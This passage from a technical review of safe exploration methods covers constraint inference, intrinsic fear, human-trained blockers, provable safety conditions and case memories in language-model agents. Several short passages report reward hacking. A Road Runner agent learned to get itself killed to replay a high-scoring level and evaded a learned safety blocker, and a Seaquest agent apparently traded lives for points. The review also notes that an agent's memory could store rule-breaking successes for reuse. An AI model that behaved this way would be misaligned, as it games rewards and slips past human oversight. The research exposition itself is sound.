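The measure in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in the grid example is minus the natural logarithm of the middle row's probability. Forbidding a square in the bottom row lowers it from 2.14 to 0.13, and forbidding one in the top row as well lowers it by another 0.13, to 0. Both reductions exceed the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, so their algorithm would forbid both squares. The second constraint may well be false, because even if only the bottom row were closed, the teacher would have a 68% chance of never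 taking the top row in three trips. A single trip along the top row would rule the constraint out, so more demonstrations reduce this kind of mistake.

Adding constraints one at a time may not find the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds the algorithm has ruled out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints could rule out. This fraction is always more than 63%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same trade-off as a single objective that penalizes larger constraint sets.

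In a test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found forbidden states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which the agent would hardly ever have done anyway because the goal was to the right. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints could fit the demonstrations closely, but many were false.

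Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on existing recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from people who had crossed the same space when it was empty. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but enough to make visits to the others unlikely. It also wrongly marked three squares elsewhere.

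### Learning constraints with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and a model of what each action does. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network, ζ(s, a), which should be close to 1 if action a is allowed in state s and close to 0 if it is forbidden. The agent first learns to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding actions the network currently scores as forbidden. The network then learns to score the expert's actions higher and the agent's lower, and the two steps repeat.

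In the bridge example, the agent first takes the lower bridge. The expert never does, so the network's score for that bridge falls until the agent switches to the upper one. Once the agent and the expert behave alike, the two adjustments cancel out. An extra training term pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the simplest, an agent is meant to go round a track and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a marked tile. Without constraints, it steps on and off the same tile instead. One recording of an expert was enough to correct this. The other two tasks used simulated robots that earn reward for the distance they cover. Moving backwards is easier for them, but the area more than 3 units behind the origin is forbidden. With 10 recordings for one robot and 45 for the other, both matched the expert.

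An adapted imitation method did equally well on these tasks, but it did worse when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned constraints to new robots. They applied constraints learned on a four-legged robot to a simpler robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from their own method let the new robots match an expert. With the imitation method's constraints, the robots had no violations but earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraints. Those constraints forbade too much, so the absence of violations is not enough to show that a constraint is right.

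The method also needs a simulator, because the agent has to try the lower bridge before the network can learn to forbid it. Anwar and colleagues note that some systems, such as industrial plants, are hard to simulate, and suggest learning from recorded data alone as future work. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) is a more recent attempt to learn constraints from safe examples. In one of its test cases, a quadcopter has to reach a goal without colliding.

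### When the premises fail

The inference assumes that the designer knows the teacher's reward. Suppose the bottom row of the grid is only muddy, and the teacher would rather make two extra moves than clean the robot. If the designer's reward leaves out the mud, the algorithm will forbid the row. Missing a real constraint is more dangerous. This can happen if the designer's reward makes a dangerous route look slow, because a teacher who avoids the route then appears to give up no reward, and the algorithm has no evidence of a constraint.

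The teacher also has to be nearly optimal. Someone may take the middle row out of habit or because they don't know about the shortcut. With β at 0.1, which describes a much less reliable teacher, forbidding a square in the bottom row makes the three trips only about 5 times as likely, instead of 400. This is a serious obstacle to using constraint inference with García and Fernández's helicopter teacher, which lost about five times as many points per flight as PI-SRL did at its best setting. An algorithm that assumes this teacher is nearly optimal might forbid states that a better policy would use.

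Finally, the teacher and the agent have to share constraints, and every demonstration has to respect them. If one of the 16 volunteers had stepped on the obstacle, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm could not have marked that square as forbidden. A person can safely cross a wet floor that would make a wheeled robot skid, so the demonstrations would contain no sign of the danger.

Scobee and Sastry's formula, which Anwar and colleagues also use, is exact only when an action taken in a given state always has the same result. In wind, the helicopter's path depends partly on chance, so the teacher may not have deliberately avoided the states the helicopter never entered.

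Even if all the premises hold, the inferred constraint may not be the one the teacher had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) considers an expert who drives through a forest without hitting any trees. The driver must also avoid getting close to a tree at a speed too high to brake in time. According to the paper, the algorithm learns the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

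That is useful for an early warning, but the set depends on the vehicle. A constraint learned from a car with good brakes would be too lax for a car with bad brakes. Anwar and colleagues' transfer tests were easier in this respect, because the same area was forbidden to every robot.

### Several constraints can fit the same demonstrations

The bottom row of the grid has three squares between the start and the goal. Forbidding any one of them closes the route, so the demonstrations are equally likely whichever of the three is forbidden. We can't identify the forbidden square from more trips between the same two corners. If the algorithm picks the wrong square, a robot that starts somewhere else may drive into the dangerous one.

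*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) deals with this by choosing new start and goal states for the teacher. In the grid, we could ask the teacher to go from the start to the middle square of the bottom row. If only one square is forbidden, the teacher's response shows which one it is. If the teacher goes straight there, the forbidden square is the one beyond the middle. If the teacher goes round and arrives from the far side, it is the one before the middle. If the teacher refuses, it is the middle square itself.

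A robot can sometimes explore to learn what a demonstration leaves unclear. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) points out that a single movement can fit several kinds of joint. A short pull on a handle, for example, may not show whether it belongs to a sliding drawer or a hinged door. The paper's robot makes exploratory movements to tell which joint it is handling. This is reasonable for a door, but not for a danger such as a cliff, where the exploratory movement could itself cause the accident.

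A few well-chosen demonstrations may be enough to infer constraints. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies how one robot can work out the constraints of a physically linked partner. In a task with two mobile robot arms, the inferred constraints differed from the true ones by 19% after one demonstration and 0.9% after eight. With fixed arms, the error fell by about half when the method used the behaviour of both robots instead of only the constrained one. Using both helps because each robot's limits affect how the other moves.

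### Remembering catastrophes

A recorded failure is more direct evidence of danger than a detour is. In PI-SRL, the agent discards this evidence when it deletes its list of changes after a poor episode. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that keeps this evidence.

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) are neural networks that estimate Q-values. Once a DQN agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new training data contain almost no catastrophes. The network gradually loses what it learned about them, and the agent has to repeat the mistake to relearn it. A large penalty doesn't solve this, because the record of the penalty eventually drops out of the training data too.

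Lipton and colleagues therefore train a second network, the fear model F, on two permanent collections of states. After a catastrophe, the last k states before it go into the danger collection and the earlier states of that episode go into the safe one. The number k is the fear radius. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each collection, and its output is the estimated probability that a catastrophe is near. The agent subtracts this from the target for its Q-values:

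target = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The published formula leaves out γ, although the ordinary Q-learning target in the same paper includes it. Suppose the reward is 0.9, the next state is worth 20, γ is 0.99 and λ is 40. The target is 20.7 if the fear model's output is 0 and 8.7 if it is 0.3.

The fear model estimates how close a state is in time to a catastrophe, so unlike García and Fernández's rule, it doesn't depend on a measure of distance between states. But the fear radius has to suit the task. In pole-balancing, some agents with a radius of 5 kept failing because the fear model warned them only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20.

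They also designed a simple game in which the agent earns more the higher it climbs on a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary DQN agent kept dying throughout training, while every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Training the ordinary agent more often on its stored catastrophes did not help, which suggests that labelling the states that lead up to a catastrophe matters.

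Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three Atari games tested. It reduced the number of lost lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points. This was possible because fear only lowers the value of an action and doesn't stop the agent from taking it.

They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters danger states with probability at most ε, the fear penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.005 at λ = 0.5 but 0.4 at λ = 40, which would be a large loss. They don't prove a limit on the number of catastrophes.

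### Learning when a person would say no

Intrinsic fear needs real catastrophes as training examples. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) instead uses examples from a person who intervenes before a catastrophe happens. The person watches every frame of a slowed-down game and substitutes a safe action when the agent is about to do something catastrophic. The agent also receives a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions and then replaces the person permanently. The researchers set it to block an action whenever its prediction was uncertain.

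They tested this on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers. The agent was not allowed to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defences in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person could prevent each of these just before it happened. After about 4.5 hours of human oversight per game, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

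Preventing deaths was harder in Road Runner, where they fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, or one in every 10,000 frames. An earlier Blocker had seemed to work until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to move to the top right corner of the screen and wait there to be killed. Dying let it repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker had probably failed to detect the danger because this position looked unlike its training examples. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and trained the Blocker again, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

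The experiments also support Lipton and colleagues' account of forgetting. Agents that received penalties for catastrophes but were free to cause them never completely stopped doing so. Even an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 80 games. When the researchers stopped its learning and had it always take its preferred action, it made no attempts.

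Saunders and colleagues calculate the labour as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per frame, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of frames the person has to watch for each of them. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A safer agent therefore makes human oversight more expensive, because the person has to watch so many harmless frames. One remedy that Saunders and colleagues suggest is an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them.

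Later methods use interventions differently. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF gives the agent a negative reward when a person starts to intervene, so the person's corrections don't have to be nearly optimal. UniIntervene++ trains a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, with a person intervening only as a last resort.

### Asking a teacher about dead ends

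Some failures, such as a part rolling out of reach, leave the robot intact but make the task impossible. Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2014), in *Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning*, call these dead ends. Their robot represents each action with rules that list its conditions and the probabilities of its effects. When the robot can't find a plan, it asks the teacher, who either demonstrates a new action or confirms that the robot has reached a dead end.

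After a dead end, the robot looks for the smallest change that would make the task possible again. In one test, a car has a 35% chance of a flat tyre on each move, and the shortest route has no spare tyres. If the car is stuck with a flat tyre, the smallest change is to have a sound tyre. The robot finds that moving can cause a flat tyre and marks moving as dangerous. From then on, it simulates every possible result of a move before making it. If the chance of a dead end is above an accepted level, which starts at zero, it asks the teacher. The teacher either approves the move or shows a safer one, such as a longer route with spare tyres.

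After 15 episodes, the robot that checked for dead ends reached its destination 98% of the time, compared with 88% for one that didn't. It needed only about one extra demonstration on average. In a simulated assembly task, where the robot had to learn to stand a peg upright before gripping it, 0.9 extra demonstrations raised its success rate above 90%. Martínez and colleagues also used the method on a real robot but did not collect systematic results.

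The robot can learn a lot from a few questions because a rule applies to every similar situation, but a wrong answer can then do harm in all of them. If the teacher approves a move with a 35% risk, the robot accepts that level of risk for the rule from then on, even in situations where a safer move exists. *Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning* describes a robot that looks for a safe alternative itself and asks the teacher only if it can't find one. *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* stores dead ends with variables in place of particular objects, so an accident with one peg can serve as a warning about all pegs.

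### Safe cases and failures compared

An agent that relies on safe cases treats any state unlike them as dangerous, so it needs more of them to use a larger area. If it relies on failures instead, every state that doesn't resemble one counts as safe, and the number of failures it needs grows with the number of ways to fail.

| Method | Examples | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from safe cases | up to 49,735 for the helicopter | a teacher on call | dangers close to a safe case |
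| Constraint inference with a network | 1 to 45 recordings | a simulator and a known reward | dangers the teacher had no reason to approach |
| Intrinsic fear | every catastrophe during learning | the catastrophes | the first catastrophe of each kind |
| Human blocking in Pong | 120 catastrophic examples | 4.4 hours of watching | dangers unlike the examples |
| Dead-end rules | at least one dead end | about one extra demonstration | causes the robot can't describe |

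For a helicopter, safe cases are the better starting point, because it can crash in many ways and each crash is expensive. But even one failure can correct a mistake that safe cases can't reveal. The robot on the line had safe cases at every whole number from 0 to 5 and a cliff edge at 5.5, and the distance rule wrongly counted 5.8 as known. If we store a failure at 5.8 and judge each position by its nearest case, everything beyond 5.4 counts as dangerous, so the boundary falls just short of the edge. A failure stored at 6.5 would put the boundary at 5.75, which is past the edge. The most useful failures are the ones closest to the safe region, and a person who blocks a move from 5 to 5.8 can supply one without letting the robot fall.

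## What can be proved about staying near known cases

García and Fernández relied on test flights to judge whether a policy is safe, but a policy that passes every test could still crash on the next flight. A proof can cover every flight, but only if its assumptions hold, which can be hard to check. For simple systems, we can work out a condition that guarantees the agent stays in known states.

### A condition for staying in known states

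The following derivation is the author's own. It applies to a system without wind or other randomness, and it makes two assumptions:

- Changing the state by a distance x changes the next state by at most L_s × x, and changing the action by y changes the next state by at most L_a × y.
- If the agent takes the stored action in a stored state, the state that follows is also in the case base.

An agent in a known state is at most θ from the nearest case. It takes the action in that case, plus a random change no larger than z. With no random change, and starting exactly from the stored state, it would have reached another stored state. Its actual next state is therefore at most L_s × θ + L_a × z from that second stored state. This is still a known state if

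L_s × θ + L_a × z ≤ θ

The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never leaves the known region.

Suppose θ is 0.3, L_s is 0.8 and L_a is 2. With random changes of up to 0.02, the left side is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28, so the condition holds. It fails with changes of up to 0.05, because the left side is then 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34. The largest change the condition allows is 0.03.

If L_s is 1, the first term already equals θ, which leaves no room for exploration. If L_s is above 1, the condition fails even when the agent copies its stored actions exactly. L_s is often above 1 because moving objects have inertia. For example, two helicopters might start at the same point and receive the same command, with one flying 1 metre per second faster. A tenth of a second later they are 0.1 metres apart and, if drag is negligible, their speeds still differ by 1 metre per second. The distance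 between their states has grown from 1 to about 1.005, so L_s is above 1.

An agent that fails the condition may still stay in known states, because the condition does not account for corrections from other cases. L_s describes how differences grow under a fixed action, but a drifting helicopter may come closer to a different case, whose action pushes it back.

The guarantee also requires a limit on the random changes, and Gaussian noise has none. If the limit is 0.03 and σ is 0.01, the change to a single control exceeds the limit about once in 370 steps, or 16 times in a flight of 6,000 steps. If σ is 0.005, this happens about once in 85,000 flights. The designer could also have the agent redraw any change above 0.03, which restores the guarantee but rules out larger changes.

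PI-SRL's case base usually doesn't satisfy the second assumption. Its copying step stores only unknown states, so the state that follows a stored one is often close to a case without being stored itself. Replacing an action during learning also changes the state that follows it. If L_a is 2, ten replacements that each shift the action by 0.02 in the same direction could move that state by 0.4, which is more than θ. A guarantee for the original case base therefore doesn't carry over to the improved one.

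A weaker condition is enough if a teacher can correct the agent. In the failing example, the agent lands at most 0.34 from a stored state, or 0.04 outside the known region. It won't crash if there are no error states within 0.34 of any case and the teacher can always bring it back safely from that strip. The same reasoning works when L_s is above 1. If L_s is 1.1 and changes are at most 0.02, the teacher has to handle states up to 0.37 from a case. The designer has to know which states the teacher can recover from, but no longer needs small errors to shrink by themselves.

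### Keeping a way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on the agent being able to return. Most exploration algorithms with guarantees assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, but this is false if the agent can crash. The paper motivates its definition with the example of a novice flying a model helicopter, who at first stays low enough that the helicopter would still land safely if switched off.

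The agent starts with a belief, which assigns probabilities to the ways the environment might respond to its actions. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return policy would bring it home with a probability of at least δ. The agent must use the same return policy in every possible environment. If the way home is equally likely to be the upper path or the lower one, a way home exists, but the agent doesn't know which path to take.

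Moldovan and Abbeel also show that states can't always be sorted into safe and unsafe, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits a state. If each trip across a slope has a 2% chance of an accident, the agent has only a 13% chance of completing 100 trips without one. García and Fernández's distance rule gives the slope the same risk however often the agent crosses it.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They replace the many possible environments with a single average one and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is necessary because the average can be misleading. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the door home is locked. Trying a locked door again never opens it, but in the average environment each try has a 50% chance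 of success, so ten tries would almost certainly work.

For a move that is possible with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). At the door, where p is 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5. Subtracting it from the 50% chance of success gives an estimated chance of return of 0. The true chance is 50%, so the estimate is too cautious, but Moldovan and Abbeel prove that this method never overestimates the chance of return. The penalty disappears once the agent knows whether the move is possible.

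They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could slide down slopes that it couldn't climb again. Information gained is the reduction in uncertainty about the height of the terrain:

| Required chance of return (δ) | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
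| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Safety and exploration therefore don't always conflict, although the rover learned more under loose safety requirements than under strict ones.

To use this method, a practitioner needs a home state and a realistic belief about the environment. The guarantee is an average over that belief, so if the belief gives too little probability to steep craters, the rover may enter one even though the calculated chance of return is 98%. In the Mars test, the belief came from satellite measurements of the terrain. A designer working with a new helicopter may have no comparable data.

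### Expanding a safe set from measurements

García and Fernández proposed adjusting the agent's caution to its distance from danger. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) proves a guarantee for SafeMDP, an algorithm that works in a similar way. SafeMDP needs a quantity r(s) that indicates how safe a state s is, and r(s) must stay at or above a threshold h.

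The agent measures this quantity as it moves and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every state. The uncertainty is larger further away from the measurements. Let l(s) be the lowest plausible value of r(s), and let L be the most that r can change per unit of distance. If s is already in the safe set, the agent also counts a new state s′ as satisfying the threshold when

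l(s) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

This rule replaces the fixed distance θ with a radius of (l(s) − h) / L, which shrinks near danger. Suppose the robot on the line has a cliff edge at 5.5, r is the distance to the edge, h is 0 and L is 1. A precise measurement at position 2 gives a radius of 3.5, and one at position 5 gives a radius of 0.5, so both stop at the edge. If the measurement at 5 is uncertain by 0.1, the radius is 0.4. With θ at 1, the distance rule counted everything up to 6 as known, including positions past the cliff edge.

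A state that satisfies the threshold may still trap the agent, so SafeMDP also requires a safe route there and back. The agent then travels to the most uncertain safe state that might help expand the safe set, takes a measurement and repeats.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel use it for the required chance of return. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements the agent has identified every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The first result doesn't imply the second, because an agent that never moves is also safe.

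The practitioner has to know quite a lot in advance:

- a set of safe starting states among which the agent can travel safely
- the exact result of every action, which must not depend on chance
- a measurable safety quantity and its threshold
- the constant L, and a bound B on how irregular the safety quantity is according to the Gaussian process model

The first two assumptions are reasonable for a rover on a grid, where each move leads to a neighbouring square. The second does not hold for a helicopter in wind. The third is difficult to satisfy when nobody knows what the dangers are.

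The guarantee also requires very wide confidence intervals. They extend √β standard deviations on each side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

Here t is the current iteration number and γ is the most information that t measurements could give about the safety quantity. If B and γ are both 1, t is 100 and δ is 0.05, the interval extends about 363 standard deviations in each direction, which is so wide that the agent would hardly move.

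In their Mars simulation, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, so the intervals extended only 1.4 standard deviations. They acknowledge that this aims for safety at each iteration, as Moldovan and Abbeel's method does, rather than over the whole expedition. They also used L only to choose where to measure next, and they tuned the model's settings. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe move. This shows the algorithm can work with looser settings, but it doesn't test the theorem.

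### Asking a teacher about unfamiliar states

The theorems closest to PI-SRL concern agents that ask for help when a state is unlike any they have asked about before. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the teacher (called a "mentor" in the paper) has a fixed policy and, when asked, shows the agent what action it would take. The agent never observes how dangerous its own actions were, so it learns only from the teacher's answers.

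The main assumption is local generalization. Suppose the agent is in state s and uses the teacher's action from a similar state s′. Compared with the teacher's action for s, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step may differ by at most

L × d(s, s′)

With L at 0.1 and a distance of 0.05, the borrowed action adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

Local generalization resembles PI-SRL's premises but doesn't require nearby states to have similar best actions. Nearby states beside the obstacle in the parking task can have different best actions, but local generalization can still hold there because steering left may be almost as safe as steering right. Both run into trouble when a robot pushes a cup near a table edge. L would then have to be very large, and the guarantee would be of little use.

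Plaut and colleagues first prove that local generalization isn't enough to guarantee safety. Any agent that asks the teacher for help on a shrinking share of its steps will, in some situations, almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the teacher never would. Their proof divides the possible states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to learn about the others.

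Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in nearly every section. Each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, but after about half a million wrong guesses, the agent has only about a 4 in a million chance of having avoided catastrophe.

The agent can do better if the teacher's policy belongs to a known class of sufficiently simple policies. An example is the class of rules that steer left when a single measurement is above some cutoff and right otherwise. Each answer then also provides information about states far away. (For some classes, including this one, the proof also requires that chance play a large enough part in which states the agent meets.) The algorithm combines two kinds of question:

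1. It asks at random times and uses the answers to work out which policies in the class predict the teacher well.
2. At each step, one of these policies proposes an action.
3. If the teacher has chosen the same action in a state within a distance ε of the current one, the agent takes it.
4. Otherwise the agent asks the teacher, takes the teacher's action and stores the answer.

The first part limits how often the agent chooses differently from the teacher, and the distance check ensures that each such mistake adds at most Lε to the probability of a catastrophe. If L is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, 20 mistakes add at most 0.1 in total. Plaut and colleagues show how to choose the settings so that the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

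The distance check is stricter than PI-SRL's, because a nearby case counts only if the teacher chose the same action there. The agent also never adds exploration noise. The theorem therefore supports PI-SRL's practice of asking for help in unfamiliar states, but it doesn't cover the noise that lets PI-SRL improve on its teacher.

In the 2024 model, the agent is judged only on avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward in an environment that never resets. It compares the agent's total reward with the teacher's when both start from the same state. Under some earlier definitions, an agent was judged only on the situations it reached. An agent that fell into an inescapable pit could count as successful, since no action in the pit was better than another.

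The proof uses the fact that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how anyone defines a catastrophe. If the algorithm is safe under every definition that satisfies local generalization, the agent must reach nearly the same states as the teacher, with nearly the same probabilities, and so earn nearly the same reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's total reward over T steps falls short of the teacher's by at most T + 1 times the bound on the total added risk. With a bound of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the agent earns at most about 10 points less than the teacher, out of a possible 1,000.

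The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of variables n grows. The bounds on lost reward and on questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

For the helicopter, n is 12 and the exponent is 25/26. If we ignore the other factors in the bound, it allows the agent to ask questions on about 52% of steps over 5,000 flights of 6,000 steps each. Bringing this down to 10% would take 10²⁶ steps. These are worst cases. In practice, PI-SRL's agent called its teacher on only about 11% of steps, and the theorem can't explain why it needed so few calls.

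A practitioner needs to know a class of policies that contains the teacher's and needs a reliable way to measure how unfamiliar a state is. Plaut and colleagues compare the second requirement to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which doesn't exist. The agent doesn't need to know L, but without it the practitioner can't calculate how much risk remains after a given number of steps. The teacher also has to be safe, because the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the teacher. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

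### Avoiding what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a guarantee without using distance. Their agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%, and prefers the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

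Pure pessimism would discourage the agent from learning, so the agent lets a teacher act when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or when the teacher might do considerably better than the agent's own plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the teacher, and that the probability of it letting the teacher act approaches zero.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time also approaches 1, although the teacher might still cause one. Nobody has to tell the agent what the event is or that it would be bad.

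To see why, suppose the event is the helicopter's first crash. Alongside the true model, the agent considers one that is identical until the first crash and gives zero reward from then on. Both models make the same predictions until a crash happens, so safe experience can never count against the second one. If β is high enough, the agent always includes this model in the set it uses to compute a plan's worst-case value. Any plan that leads straight to a crash then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or calls the teacher.

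The probability that the agent causes the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true model, and c is how probable the crash model was compared with the true one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping the risk below 5% requires β to be at least 0.99995. At β = 0.95, the formula gives 50, which is no guarantee at all because a probability can't exceed 1.

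The practitioner therefore has to supply a set of models that includes the true one and know how much computation it takes to recognize the events that matter. Choosing β for a particular level of risk also requires w and c, which nobody is likely to know for a real helicopter. Starting with the teacher in control would help, because it could greatly raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. But calculating these probabilities is impractical unless the set of models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

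## Case memories in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model such as GPT-4. It reads a request in ordinary language, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as a search engine or a code runner. Its states and actions are mostly text. The model usually stays fixed while the agent works, so an agent that learns from experience has to store that experience outside the model. Some designers have returned to case-based reasoning to do this.

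A memory can help an agent succeed by showing it how it handled a similar task, or it can keep the agent from doing something harmful. The first kind is easy to mistake for the second, especially when it includes past failures. García and Fernández's case base restrained the agent, rather than just suggesting actions, only because a rule brought in the teacher when a state was unfamiliar.

### How Memento chooses which case to use

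In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. One language model, the planner, divides the question into subtasks, and another, the executor, carries them out. Each case consists of the task, the plan and a reward, which is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The agent stores failures as well as successes.

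For each new task, the agent works as follows:

1. It converts the text of the task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It retrieves a few cases, typically four.
3. It adds them to the planner's instructions, and the planner writes a plan.
4. The executor carries out the subtasks, and the planner revises the plan until it judges the task finished.
5. The agent stores the task, the plan and the reward as a new case.

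In the simpler version of Memento, the agent retrieves the cases whose embeddings point in the most similar direction to the new one. In the other version, it learns which cases are useful. A small neural network, Q(s, c), estimates the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if it consults case c. After each task, training reduces this loss:

−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

Suppose the network gave a case a 90% chance of helping. If the answer is right, r is 1 and the loss is 0.11. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 2.3, so the network lowers its estimate by much more than it would have raised it after a right answer.

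This is reinforcement learning in which the action is the choice of a case. Zhou and colleagues first develop a general version that handles tasks with several decisions and learns from temporal-difference errors. It picks cases at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), so that it doesn't always consult the same ones. If α is 0.3 and two cases have Q values of 0.9 and 0.6, it picks the first 73% of the time. The working agent consults its cases for a single planning decision, so it can learn directly from the final reward, and it takes the cases with the highest values.

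A PI-SRL agent always uses the nearest case and tries to improve the action stored there, while Memento leaves its old cases unchanged and learns which of them to use.

### What the cases add

Zhou and colleagues compared Memento with and without its case memory. A separate language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

| Benchmark | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
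| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 17.4% | 24.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Seven sets of questions for web research | 72.2% | 80.4% |

Most of the benefit came from the first case. In a separate test on the web-research questions, the agent scored 77.9% with one case, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32. Cases also helped with unfamiliar kinds of questions. When the agent collected its cases on four of the seven sets, its scores on the other three rose by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

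The best-known result needs more caution. Memento scored 87.9% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for agents that use tools, but a question counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The agent also stored its attempts between rounds, so later attempts could draw on earlier ones at the same question. With one attempt per question, the same pair of models scored 70.9%. Memento's 79.4% on GAIA's test questions is better evidence that cases carry over to new questions, because the agent used only cases from the validation questions.

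Zhou and colleagues also present rising scores over five rounds as evidence that the agent learns continually from its cases. But the agent without cases improved just as much:

| Version | First round | Fifth round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.65% | 84.47% | 5.82 |
| Most similar cases | 79.84% | 84.85% | 5.01 |
| Learned choice of cases | 80.46% | 85.44% | 4.98 |

The cases therefore can't explain the improvement from round to round. By the fifth round they added about one point, and learning which case to choose accounted for 0.6 of it.

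None of these tests measures harm. Memento's stored cases only guide the planner, which can ignore a past failure and repeat it. The agent also retrieves the closest cases even when they match poorly, so it treats no task as unfamiliar and nothing prompts it to ask for help. The agent is restrained by measures separate from its memory. Its code runs in an isolated sandbox, and a security check limits what its scripts can do.

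The memory could even make an agent less safe. The reward depends only on the final answer, so if the agent found the right answer by breaking a website's rules, it would store that plan as a success and might use it as an example for later tasks.

### The older framework applied to text

*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) applies Aamodt and Plaza's four-step cycle to language-model agents. Each case contains a problem, a solution, an outcome and background details such as when the episode happened. The language model mainly adapts the old solution, a step that older programs often carried out with hand-written rules.

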